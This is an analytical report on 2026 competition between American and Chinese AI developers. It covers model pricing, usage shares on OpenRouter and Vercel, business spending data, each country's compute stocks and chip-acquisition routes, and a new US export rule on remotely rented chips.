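American companies cut their prices quickly in the second half of 2026. On July 30, three weeks after launching the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI cut the price of the smallest, Luna, by about 80% and the middle one, Terra, by 20%, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). On August 21 it cut the price of the largest, Sol, from $5 to $4 for input and from $30 to $20 for output. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) described this as a promotion lasting at least three months.

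In July, the average task on Artificial Analysis's index cost $0.94 with Kimi K3 and $1.04 with Sol. Sol's price cut reversed that order, making K3 the more expensive model five weeks after its launch. If Sol's token use stayed the same after the cut, and the price of cached input also fell by at least a fifth, its cost per task dropped to between $0.69 and $0.83.

Anthropic focused its price cuts on cached input, the earlier text a model reuses, which is the largest part of a long agent job by volume. In September it kept Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 for input and $50 for output but cut the price of cached input by 75%, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. In November Fable 5.2 came down to $8 for input and $40 for output, with cached input at $0.20. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the same input and output prices as Fable 5.2.

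It is hard to say how much these price cuts were a response to China. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) linked them to customers leaving for cheaper Chinese models, and Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026) named both Anthropic and Chinese models as the competition. OpenAI credited efficiency, and its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* attributed a 20% fall in the cost of serving the model to one set of software improvements. That saving alone could not cover an 80% price cut on Luna, but OpenAI also made other improvements and may previously have sold Luna at a comfortable profit.

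American and Chinese prices moved closer together. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's output cost 34 times as much as that of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. By late August, it cost five times as much during DeepSeek's peak hours and ten times as much off-peak. In the autumn, GPT-6.2 Sol replaced it as the cheaper companion to a new flagship. If DeepSeek has kept its September prices, GPT-6.2 Sol's output costs 2.5 times as much as V4 Pro's at peak hours and five times as much off-peak.

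At autumn prices, the example job with 90% of the input cached costs $0.59 on GLM-5.3, $0.79 on GPT-6.2 Sol, $1.32 on Kimi K3 and $2.98 on Claude Fable 5.2. Some developers charge extra for storing text in the cache, which would add a few cents. GPT-6 Luna would cost about $0.04, less than a quarter of V4 Pro's off-peak cost, but the comparison means little until someone tests whether Luna can do the same work.

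### DeepSeek's $6 million training run

Much of the belief that Chinese AI is fundamentally cheaper goes back to DeepSeek's estimate that it cost $5.576 million to train V3, the model on which R1 was built. In its December 2024 technical report on V3, DeepSeek said that training had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, and it assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

The arithmetic is sound, and DeepSeek stated the figure's limits in its report. The figure covers only the final training run. DeepSeek expressly excluded earlier research and the smaller experiments it had used to choose the model's design, methods and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying chips. DeepSeek instead priced its own cluster as though it had rented it by the hour for just under two months. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million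 in chips.

Many people also attached the number to R1, but it describes V3. The number became famous when R1 came out in January 2025. DeepSeek later put the additional cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, which again covers only the chip time for training.

Readers then compared the cost of one Chinese model's final training run with the total budgets of American companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, offered a closer comparison that January when he said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic had trained it most of a year earlier, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls every year, so Amodei argued that V3 was roughly on the expected trend. As a competitor, he had an interest in saying so, but a gap of perhaps five or ten times, partly due to V3's later date, is far smaller than the gap between $6 million and the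 billions that American companies were spending in total.

The number is also of little use in explaining prices. Training is a one-off cost that a company spreads over everything it sells. If DeepSeek sold 100 trillion tokens over V3's life, a $5.6 million run would add less than six cents to the cost of each million tokens. Recovering $500 million over the same volume would add $5, more than DeepSeek charges for any model in the table above. A low price can therefore reflect an efficient model or an owner that isn't yet trying to recover its research costs. V4, with more than twice V3's parameters, presumably cost more to train.

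### Whether the low prices can last

A developer that charges less than it costs to run its model loses more money with each extra customer, while one that covers its running costs but not its research spending loses less as it grows.

The best evidence about running costs comes from DeepSeek, which in March 2025 published figures for a single day of serving V3 and R1. Renting the chips would have cost $87,072, and charging every user R1's full list price would have brought in $562,027. DeepSeek acknowledged that its actual income was much lower, because V3 was priced lower and the app was free. Even so, R1's list price was several times what the model cost to run.

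V4's price rise in August looks more like rationing than a sign that the June price was below cost. Running a model costs about the same at 10 a.m. as at midnight, so a price that doubles during Beijing's working day reflects a shortage of chips at those hours. DeepSeek told customers it was adjusting prices "to allocate resources more reasonably", according to Rai. In April it said that a shortage of high-end computing capacity was severely limiting V4 Pro's throughput, the amount of text the service could process. It was also raising money and preparing to list its shares, which gave it a new reason to show investors income.

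Z.ai and MiniMax published accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Z.ai reported revenue of 191 million yuan for the first half of 2025 and a loss of 2.36 billion yuan, about 12 times its revenue. Most of its spending went on research. Its overall gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, was about 50%, but nearly all of that came from installing models on customers' own machines. The margin on its cloud business, which includes selling tokens, was about zero. MiniMax reported revenue of $53 million for the first nine months of 2025, a gross margin of about 23% and a loss of $512 million. More than half of that loss came from accounting changes in the value of its shares.

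These accounts suggest that in 2025 Z.ai sold tokens at roughly what they cost to serve, which leaves no room for further price cuts unless its models become cheaper to run. But the accounts predate the models that people now compare with American ones, so they don't show what Z.ai earns on GLM-5.3 at $4.40.

Investors have been willing to fund the losses. CAISI put Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million and its market value at $65 billion in July 2026, up from $7 billion at its listing in January. The July valuation is about 600 times 2025 revenue. Z.ai also plans to sell shares in Shanghai. At its July valuation, the company can raise enough money to sell tokens at cost for years, as long as investors keep believing in its growth. American laboratories also spend heavily on research ahead of revenue, and several of their current prices are temporary offers, so this kind of subsidy isn't unique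 to China.

Open weights make the low prices of existing models more likely to last than you would expect from the companies' finances. Anyone with enough chips can host GLM-5.3 or the V4 weights that DeepSeek published in April and sell access. If Z.ai raised its price for GLM-5.3 far above the cost of running it, other hosts could undercut it. Customers have no such protection with models whose weights are private, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max.

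## Counting who uses Chinese models

Low prices shift the balance between the two countries only if customers respond to them, and there is no complete count of AI use to show whether they have. Developers publish little data on their own traffic, so outsiders rely on partial counts, such as the traffic on two marketplaces, the bills of one payments company's customers, downloads, surveys and company accounts. Chinese models are far ahead in some of these counts and far behind in others, mostly because the counts cover different people.

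### OpenRouter

OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models through one account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), a study by the venture capital firm a16z and OpenRouter, reports that the service had more than 5 million developers and over 300 models. OpenRouter publishes its traffic figures daily, which few sellers of AI do, so most headlines about Chinese models winning customers rely on them.

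Those figures cover only a small share of model use. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) lists what they exclude: developers' own services, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own machines. A company that buys directly from OpenAI doesn't appear, and Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* gives this as the likely reason OpenAI never ranked first in a year of OpenRouter data.

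OpenRouter's figures also leave out most use inside China. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, an April 2026 article from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, put use in China at 140 trillion tokens a day. OpenRouter was then processing about 3 trillion a day from customers worldwide, about 2% as much.

Even within OpenRouter, the size of the Chinese lead depends on whether usage is measured in requests or tokens. OpenRouter ranks developers by requests, and in the week beginning October 19 the five Chinese developers in its chart received 46% of them, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together received 44%. It ranks models by tokens, which include both the user's text and the model's. At about the same time, seven of the top ten models were Chinese, and they processed 98.7 trillion tokens in a week, against 22.7 trillion for the three American models. The lead is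 larger in tokens probably because Chinese models do more of the long agent jobs, which use many tokens per request. The token figures also leave out hundreds of smaller models outside the top ten, so they may exaggerate the Chinese lead.

Yicai's figures for the week to November 22 have the same weakness. Of the 210 trillion tokens OpenRouter processed that week, 111 trillion went through the six Chinese models in the top nine and 19 trillion through the three American ones. The other 80 trillion went through models below ninth place, whose nationality Yicai doesn't give, so on these figures alone the Chinese share could be anywhere from 53% to 91%. The tracker Five Badgers gives a fuller split. In its latest week as of December 3, 73% of tokens went to Chinese laboratories and 19% to American ones, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*,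 which cites CNBC.

Free models don't appear to explain the lead, since Journal du Net calculated that free Chinese models made up only about 10% of OpenRouter's traffic. A smaller problem is that some models have no known nationality. The third most-used model in the 30 days to late October was "Space Bunny Alpha", whose developer OpenRouter lists only as "stealth". Laboratories sometimes test models anonymously, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3-Flash, which it first released as "Ox Alpha".

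None of this casts doubt on the shift toward Chinese models. Journal du Net found that they were ahead almost every day from about March 19, 2026, and accounted for close to two-thirds of tokens in July.

### American companies on OpenRouter

The figures that caused most alarm in Washington cover only American companies. Park's *Chinese AI models now capture up to 46% of US enterprise token* summarises a set that CNBC published on July 7. Later that month, Bloomberg put Chinese models' share at about 60%, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). The table adds July figures from Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* and September figures obtained by CNBC and reported in Exame's *Como a IA barata da China tomou conta das empresas* (2026).

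| Period | Chinese share of companies' tokens on OpenRouter |
|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 4.5% |
| Every week from February 8, 2026 | 30% or more |
| Highest week in CNBC's July report | 46% |
| First week of July 2026 | 63% |
| Record reported in July 2026 | 58% |
| Week of September 14, 2026 | 57% to 67% |

The September range covers companies in the United States, Europe and a group of developing countries. The other rows cover American companies only.

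The figures don't form a consistent series. The 58% can be a "record" after a week at 63% only if it is an average over a longer period. Exame puts the share at 6% to 13% in February, while Park puts it already above 30% among American companies that month. Park's figure fits better with Wallstreetcn's account, in which the share tripled between mid-January and July and passed the American share in March. The level at the start of the year is uncertain, but every figure for July or later is close to 60% or above it.

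These companies are an unusual group because they choose to pay OpenRouter's fee, which is about 5% according to Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. The fee is worth paying for a start-up that wants to switch between models, but a bank with a contract for Claude has little reason to pay it. The sample therefore favors customers who are comparing models, who are the most likely to try a cheap Chinese one. Peter Walker of OpenRouter told CNBC that this year's open Chinese models can credibly handle advanced agent work, especially programming, which was not true at the end of 2025.

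### Tokens against money

OpenRouter doesn't publish each developer's share of spending, but outsiders can estimate it by multiplying tokens by prices. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) did this for the four weeks to mid-April.

| Developer | Share of tokens | Share of estimated spending | Average price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.3% | 45.8% | $7.78 |
| OpenAI | 9.8% | 24.3% | $5.23 |
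| Google | 13.3% | 7.4% | $1.16 |
| Xiaomi | 13.0% | 9.0% | $1.45 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 12.7% | 4.7% | $0.77 |
| MiniMax | 9.5% | 1.9% | $0.42 |
| DeepSeek | 6.3% | 0.9% | $0.31 |
| Z.ai | 6.0% | 5.4% | $1.88 |
| StepFun | 4.8% | 0.4% | $0.16 |

The six Chinese developers accounted for 52% of the tokens but 22% of the spending. Google charged less per token than Xiaomi or Z.ai did, so the division is partly between expensive and cheap models, not just between American and Chinese ones.

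Minevich (2026), in *The AI ‘death zone’ is here*, rounds Anthropic's position to 12% of tokens and about half of spending. If a developer has a share t of the tokens and a share m of the money, its average token earns

r = [m / (1 − m)] ÷ [t / (1 − t)]

times as much as everyone else's. With t = 0.12 and m = 0.5, r is about 7.3, so each Anthropic token earns about seven times the average of the rest. CodeSOTA's unrounded shares give 6.0. Even that is a little high, because its spending shares cover only the developers it names, who had 89% of the tokens. Anthropic's average price was 5.2 times the average for the other named developers, which is probably the best estimate.

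Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs a similar service called AI Gateway and publishes monthly figures. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers July, when Anthropic accounted for 65% of spending and 30% of tokens. The formula gives 4.4, the same ratio Vercel reports. Vercel and CodeSOTA both use list prices, so neither figure reflects discounts.

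Vercel also reports the combined share of four laboratories that publish their models' weights, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, all of them Chinese.

| Month (2026) | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |

These rows leave out Alibaba, Xiaomi and Tencent, so they understate the total Chinese share. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open-weight models together reached 62% of Vercel's tokens on August 22. That figure covers only one day, and the category can include American models.

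DeepSeek accounted for most of the growth in tokens, rising from under 1% of Vercel's tokens in April to a quarter in July, but its share of spending barely changed in July. The extra spending on Chinese models that month went to Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which sold for more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token. Chinese laboratories can therefore earn significant revenue from gateway customers when their models are good enough to justify a higher price. The four largest American laboratories still had 89% of spending, down from at least 93% in each of the previous seven months.

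In one week in late October, DeepSeek's newest V4.1 Flash processed 35.4 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, against 8.2 trillion for Claude Opus 5.5. Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) gives input prices of $0.15 per million tokens for DeepSeek and $4 for Opus. If every token had been billed at the input price, DeepSeek's tokens would have cost $5.3 million and Anthropic's $32.9 million. Output tokens and caching change both totals, but DeepSeek would need a much higher average price to close the sixfold gap.

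### What the two shares say about influence

A large token share means that developers are giving a model a lot of work. It is a poor measure of how much that work matters, because a token from a file that an agent has resent forty times counts the same as a token in a legal opinion.

Token share is also easy to lose. DeepSeek ranked seventh on OpenRouter in March and first in June. Google's share on Vercel fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July. Among Vercel's larger customers, three in four changed at least a tenth of their model mix between June and July. Switching takes one line of code. eWeek argues instead that start-ups have spent months writing code and prompts around particular Chinese models and would find those models expensive to remove. That may be true of companies that have retrained a model on their own data, but Vercel's customers seem to switch freely.

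A high token share also does not give Chinese companies much control over their users. When another company hosts an open-weight model, the developer may receive neither the customer's data nor any payment.

Spending share is a better guide than token share to which models customers trust when mistakes have serious consequences. In July, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the coding tokens on Vercel, but Anthropic received more than 80% of the money spent on coding. Spending also pays for the next generation of models.

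However, spending share can hide a loss of customers. Lindy, a start-up that makes an AI assistant, cut its model costs by 90% when it moved from Anthropic to DeepSeek, according to eWeek. Suppose ten companies each spend $100 a month on Anthropic's models and five of them make the same switch. DeepSeek now does half the work but receives $50 of the $550 spent, or 9%. Anthropic still has 91% of spending, although it has lost half its customers and half its income.

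This had not happened on Vercel by July. Total spending there rose 37% in a month and Anthropic's share of it also rose, so Anthropic's sales through the gateway grew by almost half. Part of that growth came from the return of Claude Fable 5, which had been off the market for most of June. Total spending on OpenRouter also grew, rising 7.6-fold between early January and mid-November. Paid tokens rose 44-fold over the same period, so the average price of a token fell by 83%.

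### Downloads

Open-weight models can also spread outside marketplaces. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, raises this objection to OpenRouter's data on models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Developers design these models to run efficiently on modest hardware, so people who use them have less need for a routing service. Downloads are the main evidence of use outside marketplaces.

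Chinese models lead in downloads. Minevich reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have overtaken Meta's Llama and passed a billion downloads in total. BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead*, a blog post that credits Stanford HAI, gives Chinese models a narrow lead, with 17.1% of downloads against 15.8% for American ones. The lead is wider among new models that developers made by adapting an existing one, 63% of which started from a Chinese model in September 2025. This share measures influence on other developers more directly than downloads do, because a developer has to choose a base model and then work on it.

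Download counts don't show how many people use a model. A company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it, while an automated test may download the same files every night. Counts of adapted models are also imprecise. BestHub reports more than 200,000 for Qwen, twice the figure in Luong's paper for the US-China commission.

Good test scores don't guarantee downloads either. Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model that CAISI tested in 2025, but its first-month downloads from Hugging Face were only 10% of those for DeepSeek's R1 and less than 5% of those for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Size probably explains much of the gap. K2 Thinking has about a trillion parameters, and few people have the hardware to run it, whereas the smaller version of gpt-oss runs on a good laptop. Large models can still get heavy use through paid services. Kimi K3 is nearly three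 times as large as K2 Thinking, yet it ranked eighth on Vercel by tokens within about two weeks of release.

### Businesses that pay for AI

Ramp sells corporate cards and expense software, so it can see which AI companies its American customers pay. Its sample includes businesses that don't use OpenRouter. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that 43.5% of businesses in the sample paid Anthropic in July and 39.7% paid OpenAI. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that Anthropic reached 43.8% in August.

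Ramp has no direct count of Chinese model use. The closest measure it has is the share of AI-buying businesses that pay for model-serving platforms like OpenRouter, which offer Chinese and open models among others. That share rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June and 6.1% in July. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* calls adoption of Chinese models "still very low" and finds it concentrated among companies that use AI heavily.

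This substitute can overcount or undercount the companies that use Chinese models. A company may use a serving platform only for American models, which would make 6.1% too high. A company that downloads Qwen and runs it on its own servers pays no AI company, so Ramp's data don't include it.

Ramp's 6% and OpenRouter's 60% can both be right. About 94% of AI-buying businesses on Ramp don't use a serving platform, so few of them are likely to be in OpenRouter's sample. Among the rest, a few heavy users can produce most of the tokens. The 60% share of tokens going to Chinese models therefore applies only to American companies on OpenRouter, and nobody knows the share for American companies as a whole.

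Vercel's customers are in between. About one in eight of its enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production in June, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). That count includes American models such as gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, so the share using a Chinese model can't be higher.

Other samples of companies differ widely. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey of large companies, puts OpenAI's share of spending at about 56% and finds that 44% of firms use Anthropic in production. It also cites a panel of about 1,000 medium and large companies in which roughly 85% use OpenAI and nearly 55% use Anthropic. In Ramp's data, by contrast, Anthropic is ahead. Since even the leading American company varies by sample, these samples are unlikely to give a precise figure for Chinese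 models.

Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian thinks the growth of open models has not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic. But businesses are reluctant to pay for the best American models. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reported that Claude Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic in the same July data. Most of the competition is therefore for ordinary work, where a model several months behind the frontier may be good enough.

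### Products built on Chinese models

Some Chinese models reach users under an American or Canadian name. Thomson Reuters has adapted Alibaba's Qwen into a model called Thomson-1, which will take over document-review tasks that Claude used to do. Harvey, a legal software company whose investors include OpenAI, built its Tenet model by further training Kimi K3. It previously relied on closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Harvey, which sells Tenet, says the model beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks.

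Airbnb's chief executive has said that the company relies heavily on Qwen, and Bloomberg named DoorDash as another user of Chinese models. These examples are more persuasive than a download count because established companies that could afford other models chose Chinese ones for part of their work. But there are only a handful of them, and companies that don't disclose their choice can't be counted. Users may not know either. A lawyer using Harvey, for example, may not know that the underlying model came from Beijing.

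The Chinese developers may earn nothing from such products. Nolan reports that Moonshot wants up to 30% of the revenue if Microsoft, Amazon and Google host K3 on their clouds. Talks were at an early stage in August.

### Consumer apps

ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has about 380 million monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that researches careers and global problems. ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users. The gap in monthly users is larger still, because a weekly count misses many people who open the app only once a month. The two apps barely compete, since OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, where most of Doubao's users are.

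An analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also shows US models ahead. They had more than 90% of the traffic to American and Chinese AI websites in August 2025 and 81% of app downloads in the third quarter of 2026, according to UA.News. Web traffic and downloads are different measures, so the lower second figure doesn't show that Chinese apps are gaining.

Video is the main exception to American dominance in paid use. Chinese laboratories took about 70% of the money spent on video generation through Vercel in July. ByteDance's Seedance led in both the number of videos and spending. It is a premium product, and in June it took 49% of video spending while making only a third of the videos. The market is young, and Vercel expects the shares to fluctuate.

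### Developing countries

The only regional figures on OpenRouter show little difference in the Chinese share between regions, although cheap models that anyone can download should appeal most where money is short. In the week of September 14, the share was between 57% and 67% for companies in the United States, in Europe and in a group of 82 countries across Latin America, Africa and Asia.

A pooled figure for 82 countries can't show whether Chinese models lead in any one of them, because the countries with the most software companies will dominate it. It also covers only firms that buy through a routing service. It would miss a government office that runs Qwen on a local server, and the much larger number of people who use a free chatbot on a phone. This evidence is too limited to support claims that China has already won the developing world, but the same gaps would hide a Chinese lead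 if one existed.

### Revenue

Unlike OpenRouter's token counts, company revenue covers customers everywhere, including those in China, but it misses free use and undercounts cheap use. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

The six Chinese companies' tenth of the revenue could represent much more than a tenth of the use. On Vercel, open-weight tokens sold for about a seventh of the price of the leading American laboratories' tokens. If that ratio held everywhere and all the revenue came from tokens, the six companies would be selling about 70% as many tokens as OpenAI and Anthropic. Many customers pay for subscriptions instead, so this figure only illustrates how far revenue can understate use when prices are low.

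DeepSeek's revenue was 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) in the first seven months of 2026, about ten times its revenue for all of 2025. That averages about $10 million a month. Its models led OpenRouter from June, and Asplund's estimate of OpenRouter's own income implies that customers were spending at a rate of over $200 million a month there in July. Even if DeepSeek earned twice its average that month, its income from all sources would have been under a tenth of that spending, while its models processed about a fifth of the tokens. Part of the difference arises because some of the spending on DeepSeek's models goes to other companies that host them.

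DeepSeek still lost 715 million yuan over the period, but its gross margin on paid developer access was 82.9%, so it was not selling those tokens below cost.

### Where Chinese models lead

A lasting shift in use has to show in both tokens and money, and Chinese models meet only the first condition. They have led OpenRouter by tokens since March and gained quickly on Vercel, and both services also offer American models. In money, they trail on every broad measure and lead only in video.

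Chinese models are probably also the most common starting point for developers who adapt an open model, and they dominate in China, where the leading American companies don't sell directly. American companies lead among ordinary businesses, among consumers outside China, and in coding and other work where errors have serious consequences. A rising Chinese share of spending on Vercel and similar services would change this picture most, because customers who pay for a more expensive model such as Kimi K3 must be choosing it for its quality as well as its price.

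## Judging whether Chinese laboratories can keep pace on chips, power and people

Developers on marketplaces such as OpenRouter switch models easily, so Chinese laboratories will retain those customers only if they keep releasing better models. Their ability to do so depends mostly on compute, and American companies have several times more of it. Since November 19, 2026, the US government has also restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

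### What a shortage of chips does

Pre-training takes the most compute at once. Tens of thousands of chips work on a single job and exchange results constantly, so they need very fast connections and usually sit in one place. A laboratory can't easily combine the same number of chips spread over fifty small sites. Post-training generally takes less compute, and a laboratory can repeat it several times on one pre-trained base. Serving users takes more compute with every new customer, but the work is easy to divide because each request needs only a small group of connected chips.

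A laboratory that runs short of computing power can't ignore its paying customers for long. It can limit their use, as DeepSeek did in August by raising its prices for Beijing's working hours. It can also publish its models' weights so that others can run them for users. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American infrastructure has become a platform for spreading Chinese models. But the laboratory still has to do its next pre-training run itself.

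A shortage therefore shows first in the size of new base models and the time between them. Test scores may keep rising for months, because laboratories can still improve an old base model through post-training, as they did for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### How much compute each country has

Researchers count chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100. The unit ignores memory and software, which matter more for serving users than for training.

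In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that Chinese companies had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents through all routes, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The central estimate was about 14% of the world total. A second ChinaTalk study reached nearly the same number by estimating the compute needed to train and serve China's models. Even so, ChinaTalk says it is confident only to within a factor of ten.

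Later estimates are higher. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the total at 4.6 million and expects 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that Chinese companies rented about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in large clusters abroad, and that these made up about a fifth of their compute, which implies a total of roughly 6 million. The increase reflects both real growth and differences in method.

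The American lead ranges from about twofold to fiftyfold, depending on what one compares. The two data-centre figures below come from Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) and Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi's *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026). The others come from ServerNews, 80,000 Hours, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* and Epoch AI's study of Huawei's chip plans.

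| Comparison | American lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training AI, 2026 | 16 times | ServerNews |
| All compute in the US against all that Chinese firms can reach, 2027 | 6 to 7 times | Rhodium Group |
| Compute produced in a year | 50 times | 80,000 Hours |
| Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2026 | 26 times | Epoch AI |
| Largest US site against Huawei's Horinger | 14 times | Cottier and Bye |
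| Power capacity of all data centres, end of 2026 | 2.3 times | Everlyn and colleagues |

The 16-fold lead that 80,000 Hours reports for AI computing power generally is too large to describe all chips. Sixteen times 4.6 million is about 74 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk put the world total in April at 20 million, and adding everything Nvidia will make in 2026 raises that to only 43 million. ServerNews reports the ratio for training alone, which makes more sense. Rhodium's ratio of six or seven is the better guide to the whole stock of chips.

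The production ratios are higher than the stock ratios because Chinese companies get most of their compute from American-designed chips. If the US government closed every route to those chips, the stock ratios would gradually move toward the production ratios.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Huawei doesn't publish its computing capacity, so Cottier and Bye estimated it from satellite images. They measured the cooling units on and around each building to work out how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the machines inside could draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, for a total of 286 megawatts. Blurred fan blades and water vapour over the cooling towers indicated that three of the four buildings were running.

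Cottier and Bye then assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling four months earlier. That gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger therefore has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The 90% range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% to 12% of Colossus 2, so Horinger is much smaller even at the top of the range. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI checked its power estimate against the campus's substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts). Two other Chinese sites might match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today.

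Comparing one pair of sites can't give a national ratio, since a country could have many medium-sized centres. The comparison is still relevant to pre-training, which needs one very large cluster.

### How Chinese laboratories get chips

This is ChinaTalk's April count by route.

| Route | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
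| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

American designs account for about two-thirds of the total. The Institute for Progress expects a similar share, about 65%, in 2027.

**Legal purchases** changed with US export rules. Nvidia sold China its A100 until October 2022, then the slightly weakened A800 and H800 until October 2023, then the much weaker H20 until April 2025. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips, including Nvidia's H200. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying the H200, to protect Chinese chipmakers. This year, according to 80,000 Hours, Chinese firms instead bought more than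 a million gaming graphics cards that fall just under the export limits.

Smuggling is the hardest route to measure. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news broke that executives at the server maker Supermicro had allegedly plotted to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

Renting is the largest route, and it was mostly legal. Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent them in Malaysia. In 2025 four engineers flew there from Beijing, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. ChinaTalk doubted in April that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs, but its November article takes the opposite view. Rented chips tend to sit in bigger clusters than Chinese-made ones, so they make up about a third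 of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models. ChinaTalk also cites Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories, which could only have rented or smuggled them.

### The rule on rented chips

The new rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) targets Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips. Anyone who exports or transfers these chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, in any foreign country, that provides a "significant" amount of compute to a company that is based in China or has a Chinese parent. The data centre's operator also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers later.

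Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million points of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of arithmetic capacity. Reuters converts this to about 750 H100s, and ChinaTalk to 760. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't get under the threshold by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings.

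DeepSeek's final training run for V3 in 2024 took 2.788 million chip-hours. On 750 chips of the same class, it would take about 3,700 hours, or five months, compared with just under two months on DeepSeek's own cluster. V3 is small by current standards. A laboratory could still rent several unconnected clusters below the threshold to serve users, but it couldn't pre-train a new flagship on them in a reasonable time.

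Operators that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, and the bureau's December 1 guidance gave the deadline as February 17, 2027, according to VOA. The bureau reviews applications case by case and has published no criteria, so it is not yet clear how many it will approve. The stated penalty for continuing without a licence is "future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions.

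The rule has weak points. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks videos or products. Most of the known rented capacity is in the Malaysian state of Johor, and the operator of the two largest sites there earns 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If the bureau reads the exemption broadly, much of that capacity could remain available. ChinaTalk also notes that the rule does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, but expects the government to clarify this.

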